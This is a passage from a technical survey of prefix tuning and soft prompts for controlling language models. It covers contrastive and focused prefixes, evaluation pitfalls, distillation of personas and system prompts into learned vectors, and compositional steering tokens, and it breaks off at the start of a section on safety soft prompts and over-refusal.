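$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t\log p_M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

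The scoring model $M$ is usually larger than the one under test, and a low value means that $M$ predicts the text well. Many studies also measure diversity with distinct-$n$, the number of different $n$-word sequences divided by the total number. Some also pay people to rate or compare the outputs.

A classifier can give a high score to text that has the attribute only on the surface. The risk is greatest when the classifier and the prefix are trained on the same kind of data. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, trained topic prefixes on one half of AG News and the topic classifier on the other half. Both could learn the style of newswire prose along with the topics, so the classifier may well label a continuation as business news when it merely sounds like a business story. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text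 Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, describe the reverse problem, in which researchers often use classifiers trained on film reviews to judge continuations of news or chat, where the learned cues may not apply.

The choice of classifier can also change how systems rank. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, scored the same outputs with three sentiment classifiers. GeDi, which uses a second language model to reweight next-token probabilities, got 95%, 98% and 81%. Prior CTG, a prefix-based system, got between 92% and 93% from all three, so it ranked below GeDi on two classifiers and above it on the third.

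A different weakness of perplexity is that it can be better for repetitive text than for unusual but well-written text, because repetitive text is easier to predict. Lorandi and Belz prefer a measure called SLOR, which takes the text's log-probability under the model and subtracts the log-probability the words would have with no context, so that text is penalised less for using rare words. The two measures agreed almost perfectly on the specialised sentiment systems but disagreed on large prompted models. Falcon-40B-Instruct, for example, had a perplexity above 3,000, near the bottom of the list, but a middling SLOR. The study had no human ratings, so it cannot show which measure was more accurate.

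### Contrastive prefixes

Qian and colleagues tackled the weak link between likelihood and the wanted attribute by training the prefixes for opposing attributes together. Each labelled text then trains all of them, because its own prefix should make it likely and the other prefixes should make it less likely. The loss combines two terms,

$$\mathcal{L}=\omega_1\mathcal{L}_{LM}+\omega_2\mathcal{L}_d,\qquad
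\mathcal{L}_d=-\log\frac{p(x\mid H_y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid H_{y'})},$$

with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Here $p(x\mid H_y)$ is the product of the token probabilities under prefix $H_y$, and the formula assumes that all attributes are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the fraction in the discriminative loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the probability that $x$ has attribute $y$, so the frozen model and its prefixes act together as a classifier.

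Suppose a positive review has 100 tokens, and each is 2% more probable under the positive prefix than under the negative one. The whole review is then $1.02^{100}$, or about 7.2, times as probable under the positive prefix. Dividing its probability under the positive prefix by the sum of its probabilities under both gives 7.2/8.2, or 0.88. The loss is the negative logarithm of this fraction, 0.13. Gradient descent can reduce the loss further by making the review more likely under the positive prefix or less likely under the negative one.

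Features that both sets of reviews share cancel out of this ratio. For example, if both prefixes make "film" twice as likely, the factor of two appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The discriminative term therefore concentrates training on the differences between the two sets. It does not remove the film-review style, which the likelihood term, with four times the weight, still rewards. It also does not help with incidental features that are more common in one set.

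The researchers tested 10-position prefixes on GPT-2 Medium. For sentiment, they generated 45 completions for each of 15 short openings and scored them with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. For toxicity, they used 203 openings from web text that tend to lead to toxic continuations. The baselines included a text prompt, such as "This is a positive review:", and PPLM, which adjusts the model's hidden activations at every token using the gradient of an attribute classifier. The table gives attribute accuracy for sentiment and topic, toxicity scores for the toxicity task, and perplexity for all three.

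| Method | Negative / positive | PPL | AG News topic | PPL | Toxicity | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 44% / 56% | 14 / 14 | 25% | 14 | 57% | 37 |
| Text prompt | 72% / 74% | 15 / 15 | 70% | 15 | 62% | 39 |
| Prefix, likelihood only | 65% / 76% | 14 / 14 | 86% | 24 | 52% | 79 |
| Contrastive prefix | 80% / 83% | 14 / 14 | 92% | 23 | 22% | 85 |
| PPLM | 54% / 83% | 14 / 16 | – | – | 30% | 149 |
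| GeDi | 97% / 96% | 151 / 106 | 96% | 119 | 21% | 166 |

Among the tasks in the table, the discriminative term helped most on toxicity. Qian and colleagues suggest that detoxification means avoiding certain words in certain contexts, and that likelihood training on clean comments gives little information about what to avoid. The gain was slightly larger on DBpedia than on toxicity. DBpedia has 14 topics instead of four, and accuracy on it rose from 57% to 90%.

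The prefix that lowered toxicity also made the text less fluent, more than doubling perplexity relative to plain GPT-2. With a contrastive prefix, toxicity was 22% and perplexity 85 when training used the full dataset, 31% and 69 with 1,000 examples, and 19% and 95 with only 24 examples per class. These prefixes seem to sit at different points on one trade-off between low toxicity and fluency, so the low toxicity at 24 examples is weak evidence that so few are enough.

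Human judges ranked the methods differently from the automatic scores. Workers saw completions from several methods side by side and picked the one that best matched the requested sentiment. They chose the contrastive prefix in 34% of cases, the text prompt in 29% and GeDi in 21%, although the classifier had put GeDi far ahead. One GeDi completion opens with a complaint that a book ends too abruptly, then breaks down into fragments and a long row of exclamation marks. A classifier could easily label it negative from the first sentence alone. For topic control, the workers preferred GeDi for relevance, but they judged the contrastive prefix to have the best language in 54% of cases, compared with 29% for the text prompt, whose output had lower perplexity but was repetitive. Agreement among the workers was only fair, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall mismatch with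 the automatic scores.

An unsupervised variant dispenses with the labels. The developer knows that the texts fall into two classes but not which text belongs to which. An encoder, made of GPT-2 and one extra layer, compares each text with the two prefixes and picks the closer one, and that prefix must then make the text likely. A hard choice between prefixes has no gradient, so training uses a smooth random approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. A second term pulls the encoder's choice probabilities towards an even split. A third replaces $\mathcal{L}_d$:

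$$\mathcal{L}_c=\max\big(m-\lVert p(z\mid x)-p(\bar z\mid x)\rVert_2,\,0\big)^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the chosen prefix, $\bar z$ the opposite one and $m$ a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the two prefixes explain the text unequally enough. Afterwards, someone has to read samples to find out which prefix is which.

This worked well for toxicity, which fell to 18%, or to 60% without the third term. It failed for negative sentiment, with only 41% of outputs negative, compared with 44% with no prefix. Qian and colleagues think the encoder may have divided the reviews by some criterion other than sentiment. Without labels, another feature that splits the data neatly can satisfy the training objective as well as sentiment does.

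### Subtracting a general prefix

Focused Prefix Tuning, the method of Ma and colleagues, tries to deal with incidental features when the model generates text. The developer trains a specific prefix on, say, the positive reviews, and a general prefix on the whole dataset with the labels ignored. The general prefix should capture what all the reviews have in common. At each step the model runs once with each prefix, producing two sets of logits, the scores for every vocabulary token before they become probabilities. The method combines them as

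$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha\,z_{\text{specific}}-(\alpha-1)\,z_{\text{general}}\big),$$

after first ruling out tokens that the specific prefix makes very unlikely. The constant $\alpha$ is greater than one and sets the strength.

Say the specific prefix gives "film" a logit of 4 and "wonderful" a logit of 2, and the general prefix gives them 4 and 1. With $\alpha=2$, "film" stays at 4 and "wonderful" rises to 3. "Wonderful" goes from 0.14 times as likely as "film" to 0.37 times as likely.

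The example also shows that the method can't remove what the two prefixes share, such as the film-review style. The combined logits equal $z_{\text{general}}+\alpha(z_{\text{specific}}-z_{\text{general}})$, so the difference between the prefixes grows while the shared style keeps its original strength and becomes weaker only relative to that difference.

| Method on GPT-2 Medium | Sentiment accuracy | Perplexity | Bias | Topic accuracy |
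|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 53% | 69 | 27 | 34% |
| Ordinary prefix | 72% | 22 | 41 | 85% |
| Contrastive prefix | 79% | 23 | 40 | 86% |
| Focused prefix | 80% | 20 | 35 | 86% |
| Focused and contrastive | 89% | 23 | 35 | 87% |

Bias in this table is the distance between the output's science-and-technology score and a neutral 50. An ordinary prefix raised the bias from 27 to 41. Contrastive training barely changed this higher bias, as the cancellation in its loss would suggest, and the subtraction removed a little under half of the increase. The two methods address different parts of the problem, which is consistent with the much higher accuracy Ma and colleagues got when they combined them.

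They also tried subtracting the logits of plain GPT-2 instead of those from the general prefix. Sentiment accuracy fell to 68%, below that of an ordinary prefix, probably because the difference between a positive-review prefix and plain GPT-2 contains the film-review style as well as the sentiment, so the formula amplifies both. This is the best evidence that the general prefix works as intended. There was little to gain on topic control, where an ordinary prefix had added no bias. The formula needs a second forward pass, which raised the time per sample from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

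### Prefixes chosen to suit the input

In the methods so far, the developer picks an attribute and every output gets the same prefix. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, let part of the prefix vary with the example. A general prefix $P$ specifies the task, and a control prefix, looked up from a label $G$ that comes with the input, goes in front of it. In each attention layer $l$ the keys become

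$$K''_l=[\,\mathcal{A}(G)_{l,K};\;P_{l,K};\;K_l\,],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the lookup, and the values change in the same way. Likelihood training updates the general prefix on every example but a control prefix only on examples with its label.

The control prefixes were tested with frozen T5-large and BART models on ordinary writing tasks with an extra label, such as the topic of a set of facts or the section of a news site. On DART, which asks for sentences that express given facts, adding control prefixes to a general prefix raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap, from 51.2 to 52.0. The label was the one of six source datasets that an example came from, so the control prefixes were designed to learn the incidental features of each source. On news summaries, ROUGE, another word-overlap measure, rose by about 0.3 points.

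The improvement was much clearer in text simplification, where the labels described the desired output, including its length relative to the original sentence. On one benchmark, the score for agreement with human simplifications rose from 40.1 to 43.6, level with a fully fine-tuned model that used the same labels. Much of this gain may come from getting the length right, since earlier work traced most of the labels' benefit to length, and Clive and colleagues tuned the requested length on validation data.

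Likelihood training was enough to control length, but it failed for grammatical voice. In *Controllable Active-Passive Voice Generation using Prefix Tuning*, Knappich and Schrader (2023) applied the same design to voice, giving GPT-2 two control positions for active sentences and two for passive ones. The model wrote in the requested voice 75.7% of the time without them and 76.4% with them. The active and passive versions of a fact share most of their words, so the choice of voice has little effect on the loss.

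They then added a term that lowers the probability of words found only in the opposite version. Accuracy rose to 95.2%, but BLEU fell from 54.3 to 44.7 and the sentences conveyed the facts less accurately. If the passive version of a sentence contains "operated" and the active one "operator", the term penalises "operator" whether or not the word has anything to do with voice. This training also needed facts with sentences in both voices, which left 1,858 of the 11,516 examples. The smaller dataset may explain part of the loss in quality.

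### Retests, longer texts and instruction-tuned models

When Lorandi and Belz reran twelve published systems under common conditions, most scores changed. Of the three systems built on trained prefixes or prompts, two held up fairly well. Prior CTG, which uses GPT-2 Medium, fell from a published 99.7% to 91.6% on sentiment and from 97.8% to 89.7% on topic. DisCup, which trains prompts for GPT-2 Large with help from a classifier, fell from 94.3% to 92.2%. The third, Multi CTG, scored at chance on both sentiment and topic. The largest drop was for DExperts, which uses two fine-tuned helper models and fell from 95.4% to 50.5%, about chance for a choice between positive and negative. These chance-level scores probably mean that the control signal never reached the model, rather than that the original papers inflated their claims.

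The opening phrases have hardly changed since GPT-2. *ILRR* (2026) steers a newer type of language model that fills in masked tokens, but it still uses the same 15 phrases for sentiment, including "The chicken" and "The lake".

Contrastive prefixes also lose control of the topic as the output gets longer, which Qian and colleagues could not see because they stopped at 50 tokens. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, tested outputs of up to 512 tokens on GPT-2 Medium and found that topic accuracy fell from 89% at 64 tokens to 69% at 512. The measured attention to the prefix shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text, as expected from the shared denominator of $\lambda$. *LaPA²* counters this by adding $\alpha\ln(l/l_{\text{pre}})$ to every prefix score before the softmax, where $l$ is the total length, $l_{\text{pre}}$ is the length of the prefix, and $\alpha$ is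 a strength setting unrelated to the one above. If all scores are equal before the adjustment, a 20-position prefix in front of 500 tokens gets 3.8% of the attention without it and 17% with $\alpha=1/2$.

The correction raised accuracy at 512 tokens from 69% to 74%, recovering about a quarter of the accuracy lost with longer text. Dilution is probably not the whole explanation, since an ordinary likelihood-trained prefix kept its topic accuracy near 70% at every length even though its share of attention also shrank. The same experiment shows how perplexity can mislead. With the correction, the ordinary prefix's perplexity at 512 tokens improved from 12.5 to 9.2 because the text became more repetitive, with the share of distinct three-word sequences dropping from 56% to 37%.

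The larger change since 2022 is that developers can now simply ask the model for the sentiment or low toxicity they want. On GPT-2, the prompt "This is a non-toxic comment:" made toxicity slightly worse. Ashok and Póczos tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, open models from 2023, and had people rate the outputs from 1 to 10. When asked for a positive continuation, Mistral scored 8.1 for sentiment, compared with 7.5 for the better of two specialised control methods on the same model and 8.0 for text written by one of the researchers. For avoiding toxicity, the scores were 7.9, 7.5 and 7.9, in the same order. The individual gaps are close to the margin of error, but prompting did better across their datasets and tasks. It did less well on structural requirements, such as an exact number of words.

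Lorandi and Belz reached the opposite conclusion with automatic scores. Llama-2-70B-chat, prompted with instructions alone, scored close to Prior CTG on sentiment (91% against 93%) but far below it on topic (56% against 84%). All three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, so Llama-2 may have lost points for writing about a topic such as business in a style unlike that of news reports. The human ratings better indicate whether a reader would notice the attribute. Llama-2 also dates from 2023, and current models follow instructions far better.

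Neither study trained a prefix for an instruction-tuned model, and Yang and colleagues used only text prompts with their larger models. The studies therefore compare old prefixes on small models with prompts on large ones, and do not show how much a trained prefix could add to a model that can already follow instructions. Wang and colleagues infer that few developers have tried training one, because prefixes for current models rarely appear in public repositories. They attribute this to low accuracy and unstable training.

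## Turning personas and instructions into learned vectors, and combining them

A model that follows written instructions can produce the training data for its own soft prompt. For example, a developer with a long description of a patient tutor can collect the model's answers with that description in the context, then train a soft prompt until the model gives much the same answers without the description. This is distillation into a prompt, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The student is the frozen model with the soft prompt, and the teacher is either the same model with the written description or a further-trained copy of the model.

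Sentiment prefixes trained on film reviews can also learn features of the reviews that have nothing to do with sentiment. Distillation avoids much of this problem when the teacher is the same model, because teacher and student then differ only in their prompts and the soft prompt gains nothing from imitating unrelated features of other people's texts. However, the soft prompt also copies the teacher's mistakes, including any errors in how the model interprets the description of the tutor.

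### The distillation loss

Let $P$ be the soft prompt, $c$ the written description, $x$ a user's question and $y$ the teacher's answer. At every token of $y$, the loss compares the teacher's probabilities for the next token with the student's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KD}(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid P,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

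The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ match and grows when $q$ gives too little probability to tokens that $p$ favours.

Suppose the description is of a pirate and the user asks a yes-or-no question. The teacher gives "Aye" a probability of 0.7, "Yes" 0.2 and everything else 0.1. With an untrained soft prompt, the student's probabilities are 0.01, 0.8 and 0.19. Treating "everything else" as one token, the divergence is 2.63. If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.09. Ordinary likelihood training would use only the word sampled from the teacher. One time in five that word would be "Yes", and the update would push the student away from the persona.

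Many implementations first divide the logits of both models by a temperature above 1, which flattens the distributions. At a temperature of 10, a token that was 1,000 times as likely as another becomes only about twice as likely. The student then has to match the teacher's ranking of unlikely tokens as well as its most likely token.

For a teacher with further training, $p_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)$ replaces $p_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)$, where $\theta'$ is the new weights. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler version for their reinforcement-learning teachers. They sampled the teacher's answers, kept those that a checker marked correct and trained the soft prompt to make them likely. Without the filter and the division by length, the same soft prompt would minimise both this loss and the divergence at a temperature of 1, because the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the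 soft prompt cannot affect.

In all these versions, the student trains on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the student on answers it wrote itself and reports higher accuracy than the usual approach, including with system prompts for medical questions and for detecting hateful text. But the method distils the system prompt into the model's weights, so a developer cannot remove the result as easily as a soft prompt.

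### One vector in place of a system prompt

A system prompt is text that a developer puts in front of every conversation. Dong, Jia and colleagues compressed such prompts into a soft prompt of a single vector in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2026, first posted in November 2025).

Earlier researchers had found that one trained vector can make a frozen model recite a text of more than a thousand tokens. Such a vector is a poor substitute for the text itself. A model that reads a persona description does not respond by reciting it, so the vector must contain an order to recite as well as the content. Dong and colleagues therefore trained two vectors. The repeat vector $r$ carries only the order. They trained it once for each model, on about a gigabyte of ordinary text, so that the model repeats whatever comes before $r$. They then froze $r$ and trained a replacement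 vector $b$ for one system prompt $s_1,\dots,s_m$, so that the model produces the system prompt when it reads $b$ followed by $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{recon}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_\theta(s_j\mid b,r,s_{<j}).$$

Since $r$ already supplies the order, $b$ should only have to stand in for the content. Each training step combines this reconstruction loss with distillation from the model that has the full system prompt,

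$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{recon}+0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}.$$

Training needs users' questions but no model answers written by people. Afterwards the developer discards $r$ and puts $b$ in front of each question.

The role-play test used 95 characters from the RoleLLM benchmark, each with a description of about 337 tokens. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4, and the table gives the percentage of comparisons that the tested model won.

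| Input before the question | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 42 | 60 | 39 |
| Full system prompt | 48 | 65 | 69 | 95 |
| Recitation vector | 0 | 18 | 21 | 52 |
| Ordinary soft prompt, 1 vector | 32 | 37 | 47 | 66 |
| Ordinary soft prompt, 16 vectors | 14 | 28 | 29 | 40 |
| 1 vector, distillation only | 35 | 52 | 55 | 72 |
| 1 vector, distillation and reconstruction | 47 | 67 | 66 | 93 |

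The ordinary one-vector soft prompt did worse than no prompt on the two larger Llama models. Some of its answers were multiple-choice lists ending in "Answer: A", although nobody had asked for one. Sixteen vectors did even worse, so having too few parameters cannot be the cause. The training target is the more likely cause, since Dong and colleagues trained these soft prompts on the benchmark's annotated answers. Training a single vector on the teacher's outputs instead raised the win rate by 4 to 15 points.

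Reconstruction added another 11 to 21 points, but only when combined with distillation. When the targets were the annotated answers, it lowered the score on three of the four models. Dong and colleagues think reconstruction keeps the vector from settling on a brittle solution. It may also help because training used few questions (100 to 180 were enough), and reconstruction covers parts of the description that those questions don't, such as an instruction not to admit to being an AI, which the trained vector preserved in their examples.

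A single vector reportedly keeps about 99% of the full prompt's performance, averaged over role-play and a mathematics test. That ratio overstates the vector's effect, because the models win many comparisons even without a prompt. A fairer measure is the share of the prompt's improvement that the vector keeps, which was at least 97% on three models but only 65% on Llama 3.1 8B.

This is still a lot for one vector to capture, because a one-position prompt can only add the same vector, in varying amounts, to a head's output. Much of the effect of a 337-token persona therefore seems to reduce to adding a nearly constant vector to each head's output, as one would expect if the description mostly selects behaviour the model already has.

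The saving for these personas is modest. The model produced its first word 10% to 23% sooner, and it took about 481 requests to save as much computation as the training had used. The 3,000-fold compression in the paper's summary comes from much longer prompts full of example dialogues from the Harry Potter novels.

### Personalities from scores and from people's writing

Dong and colleagues' method needs a new vector for every character. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, instead trained a small network that turns any personality profile into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. A profile consists of a score from 0 to 100 for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

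The network trained on about 46,000 dialogue responses with known profiles, using the ordinary likelihood loss. A second loss trained the model to fill in personality questionnaires as a person with that profile would. For an extraversion score of 75, for example, the target is 4 out of 5 for a statement an extravert would agree with and 2 out of 5 for one an extravert would reject. This second loss was essential. In the main test, two copies of the model with different profiles held a conversation, and a judge decided which copy showed more of a given trait. Without the questionnaire loss, the judges were right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

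With both losses, the soft prompt alone reached 71% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 69% for a text prompt that stated the five scores. With about 100 conversations per method, that difference could easily be chance. The soft prompt also made the dialogue less natural, at 38 out of 100 compared with 46. To repair this, the complete method adds a LoRA adapter, which Cho and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse replies. This raised the first score to 75% and naturalness to 43.

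Human raters gave all the methods higher scores. They identified the trait correctly 79% of the time for the complete method and 73% for a text prompt, and rated naturalness at 68 and 74 respectively. Steering vectors matched the complete method on trait identification but scored only 20 for naturalness.

On questionnaires it had not trained on, the complete method missed its target scores by about 10 points, compared with about 21 for the text prompt. However, the complete method had an advantage because it was the only one trained on other questionnaires. The gap between the methods was much smaller in conversation, which suggests that filling in a questionnaire like an extravert and talking like one are partly separate abilities.

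*Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) derives soft prompts from people's own posts, for personalities that have no description or scores. Each person in the training set gets a list of 128 numbers, and a small shared network expands the list into 24 input vectors for a frozen 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the person's posts. A further loss term, similar in purpose to the contrastive loss for sentiment prefixes, trains each person's numbers to predict their posts better than somebody else's numbers do. Without this term, the network could produce the same generic prompt for everyone. For a new person, another network predicts the 128 numbers from the posts, and about 30 seconds of further training refines them.

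Cho and Cheong then had the model answer interview questions as people outside the training set. A classifier trained on real posts predicted each person's type from the model's answers. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random person with a trait above a random person without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. On Myers–Briggs types, a popular personality scheme, the soft prompts scored 0.78. Putting five of the person's posts in the prompt scored 0.66, and a soft prompt made for a different person scored 0.47, so the effect depends on whose posts were used.

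The same method barely worked on the Big Five, where no approach scored above 0.61 on one collection of writing and correlations stayed below 0.21 on another. The Myers–Briggs labels come from what forum members wrote about themselves, and Cho and Cheong acknowledge that the classifier may partly respond to topic or vocabulary. As with the film reviews, the posts reflect a person's hobbies and favourite words as well as their temperament, and a soft prompt that captures any of these lowers the likelihood loss.

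Ratings also depend on the habits of the people who gave them. Janusko and colleagues trained soft prompts to score chatbot replies, using annotators' average scores as targets. Those scores reflect the annotators' standards as well as the meaning of a word such as "toxic". To find out how much the vectors contained, the researchers removed the written scoring rubric and trained new soft prompts without it. Qwen 3.5 9B then agreed with the annotators slightly better than before, even though no text in its input mentioned the task. Part of this gain may come from a change in how the researchers read off the score, which was now the most likely of the five digits. Llama 3.1 8B relied more on the rubric. Without it, the model's agreement with the annotators on toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

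Toxicity prompts trained on shop-assistant dialogues also improved agreement on ToxiGen, a collection of isolated statements, for all four models, so the vectors had learned more than how often each score occurs. But the longer written guideline that the annotators had used produced much of the toxicity improvement without any training. Janusko and colleagues conclude that their soft prompts mix knowledge of the task, use of the scale and the annotators' policy, and that their experiments cannot separate these. A developer who trained a tutor persona on real tutors' replies should expect a similar mixture.

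### A trained "and"

Most applications need several attributes at once, such as answers that are in Spanish and under fifty words. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate input vector for each behaviour and another vector to combine them. A steering token is a soft prompt of one vector, whereas a steering vector changes the model's residual stream.

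The first steering tokens were each trained on a single behaviour. The teacher and student are the same frozen model, but the teacher receives a question followed by an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish", while the student receives the same question followed by the steering token. The loss is the divergence above at a temperature of 10, computed on answers generated by a larger Qwen model. Training uses ten paraphrases of each instruction to keep the token from fitting one wording. The tokens worked about as well as the written instructions on Qwen3-8B, with 92.0% compliance for the tokens and 91.7% for the instructions.

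Next they froze these tokens and trained the "and" token on pairs. The teacher now reads two instructions, and the student reads the first behaviour's token, the "and" token and the second behaviour's token. Because only the "and" token can change, training cannot improve a pair by adjusting the behaviours themselves. An extra penalty keeps its embedding $e_{\text{and}}$ at right angles to the behaviour embeddings $e_b$:

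$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{KD}+0.5\sum_{b}\cos^2(e_{\text{and}},e_b).$$

The experiments covered 15 behaviours: five languages, four ranges of word count, three styles of capitalisation and three requirements on the number of sentences. A program can check all of them, which allowed more than a million tests per model, but none is a tone or a persona. Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token without four of the behaviours. These four had their own steering tokens, so combinations with them test whether the "and" token works with behaviours it has never joined. The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3-8B that met every requirement, averaged over all orders.

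| Method | Two familiar behaviours | Two, at least one new | Three familiar behaviours | Three, at least one new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 91 | 72 | 84 | 54 |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81 | 62 | 60 | 33 |
| Joined by the ordinary word "and" | 83 | 66 | 69 | 47 |
| Joined by the trained "and" | 91 | 77 | 83 | 60 |
| Trained "and" plus written instructions | 92 | 76 | 88 | 63 |
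| Merged LoRA adapters | 82 | 45 | 58 | 18 |
| Averaged steering vectors | 2 | <1 | <1 | <1 |

The trained "and" clearly has an effect that the ordinary word lacks. It also works for three behaviours, although training included only pairs. The drop in scores from familiar to new combinations is less informative than it seems, because written instructions also score lower on the new ones. The new combinations are harder in themselves. Title case in German, for example, conflicts with the rule that German capitalises every noun. The relevant comparison is between methods in the same column, where the tokens beat written instructions by 5 points on new pairs and by 5.5 on new triples.

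That lead does not hold for every model. On new triples, the tokens also beat written instructions on the smaller and larger Qwen models, by 5 and 7 points, but did slightly worse than instructions on Llama 3 8B, OLMo 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The training answers came from a Qwen model, which may have given the Qwen models an advantage. Using tokens and instructions together was more reliable. The combination beat written instructions alone on all seven models in this comparison, and on Llama 3 8B it raised accuracy on new triples from 40% to 53%.

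The tokens were also more sensitive to order than written instructions. For triples on Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders differed by 21 to 26 points with tokens and 15 to 18 with written instructions. With a fourth requirement, to answer in JSON, the difference between orders reached 60 points on a 14-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy in that setting was 54% with tokens, 64% with written instructions and 68% with both.

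The steering vectors in the last row follow the method of Panickssery and colleagues. Judges rated the answers 1.1 out of 5 for quality, so the vectors damaged the text as well as failing to control it. Adding a constant vector is badly suited to counting words, and a lower strength might have left the text intact. The result is not evidence of how well steering vectors control tone or refusals.

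### Adding skills by concatenation

Written instructions were the teacher's only advantage in the work on steering tokens. The reinforcement-learning teachers of Zhang and colleagues are a harder test of how much behaviour a soft prompt can hold, because their advantage comes from further training. The targets are skills, not styles. Zhang and colleagues measured recovery,

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{student with prompt}}-A_{\text{student}}}{A_{\text{teacher}}-A_{\text{student}}},$$

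where $A$ is a benchmark score. A version of gpt-oss-20b scored 76.5% on mathematics before reinforcement learning and 90.2% after it. With a 256-vector soft prompt, the earlier version scored 89.7%, a recovery of 96%.

Recovery was at least 90% in 22 of the 23 settings. The exception, at 88%, was a coding model whose original training questions were not public. The ratio is unreliable when the teacher gained little. One agent model has a recovery of 200% because its score rose from 43.5% to 48.7% with the soft prompt, while the teacher reached 46.1%. Larger gains are more convincing. Another model solved 24.9% of a set of software tasks on its own, 45.7% with the soft prompt and 44.1% after reinforcement learning.

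On gpt-oss-20b, a prompt of only 2 vectors recovered 51% of the gain, 8 vectors recovered 74% and 32 recovered 90%. Lengthening the prompt from 256 to 512 vectors lowered recovery from 93% to 88%.

Skill and style overlap. The mathematics prompt mainly made the model more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus", so it was more inclined to check a result before moving on. Written instructions to do the same had almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the soft prompt removed 87% of the divergence between student and teacher, compared with 2% for the best instruction. They tried only three instructions and a higher reasoning setting, so better wording might remove more. In the persona experiments, by contrast, a text prompt could already produce the desired behaviour.

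Zhang and colleagues combined skills by training four soft prompts separately for a 4-billion-parameter model and placing them one after another in the system message. During training, they put 128 to 256 tokens of unrelated text before the soft prompt in half of the examples, so that it would still work after other prompts. Adding this text raised the combination's average score from 64.5 to 66.6.

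| Soft prompts in the input | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4 |
| Instruction following | 61.0 |
| Science, instruction following | 61.7 |
| Code, science, instruction following | 63.7 |
| Maths, code, science, instruction following | 67.8 |

The last figure also reflects a better optimiser. It equals the score from training one model on all four teachers together (67.8) and exceeds the 65.4 that the soft prompts averaged when each was used alone on its own benchmark. Reversing the order changed the average by 0.1 points.

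Some prompts interfered with others. Adding the code prompt lowered the instruction-following score from 66.7 to 64.6. Removing the mathematics prompt from the full set improved coding by 1.9 points but lowered the science score by 6.5, so prompts could also help in other subjects. Training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place gave a lower final average, 65.2.

Plain concatenation works here, although steering tokens needed a trained "and". One reason could be the exposure to preceding text during training. Another is that the tests require different things. A mathematics problem needs mainly the mathematics prompt, and the other prompts only have to not interfere, whereas an answer in Spanish, in lower case and under fifty words needs three behaviours at once. Attribute control is usually more like the second case, so the results of Zhang and colleagues are weaker evidence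 that a persona, a tone and a refusal policy would combine as well.

### Serving cost and side effects

Because a soft prompt is part of the input, one server can run a single model and give each customer a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured this with gpt-oss-20b on one GPU, with 32 requests in progress and a different 256-vector prompt for each. The server produced 715 tokens per second, compared with 721 for the plain model and 299 with a different small LoRA adapter for each request. LoRA is slower here because it adds computation in every layer for every new token. A provider who needs only one adapter can merge it into the weights and avoid the extra computation.

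The test inputs were 20,480 tokens long, so the soft prompt's 256 vectors lengthened them by only 1.25%. The role-play questions of Dong and colleagues averaged 26 tokens, and 256 vectors would make such an input about eleven times as long. The vectors also take up space in the key-value cache. For gpt-oss-20b at two bytes per number, 256 vectors need up to 12.6 megabytes per request, and four combined prompts of that length need up to 50 megabytes.

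Soft prompts in the input can also affect unrelated tasks. With all four soft prompts in place, the average over six other benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 56.6, and only truthfulness fell, by 0.4 points. One of the six, XSTest, tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Its score rose from 80.4 to 88.2, although none of the four prompts targeted refusal.

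## Soft prompts trained for safer behaviour

Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests usually start with a written safety prompt, a few sentences asking for helpful answers without harmful or illegal content. These prompts also cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck Linux process, which shares a verb with questions about violence. A soft prompt trained for safety has to make the model more likely to refuse some requests and less likely to refuse others, so a fair test measures both how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

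### What a written safety prompt changes

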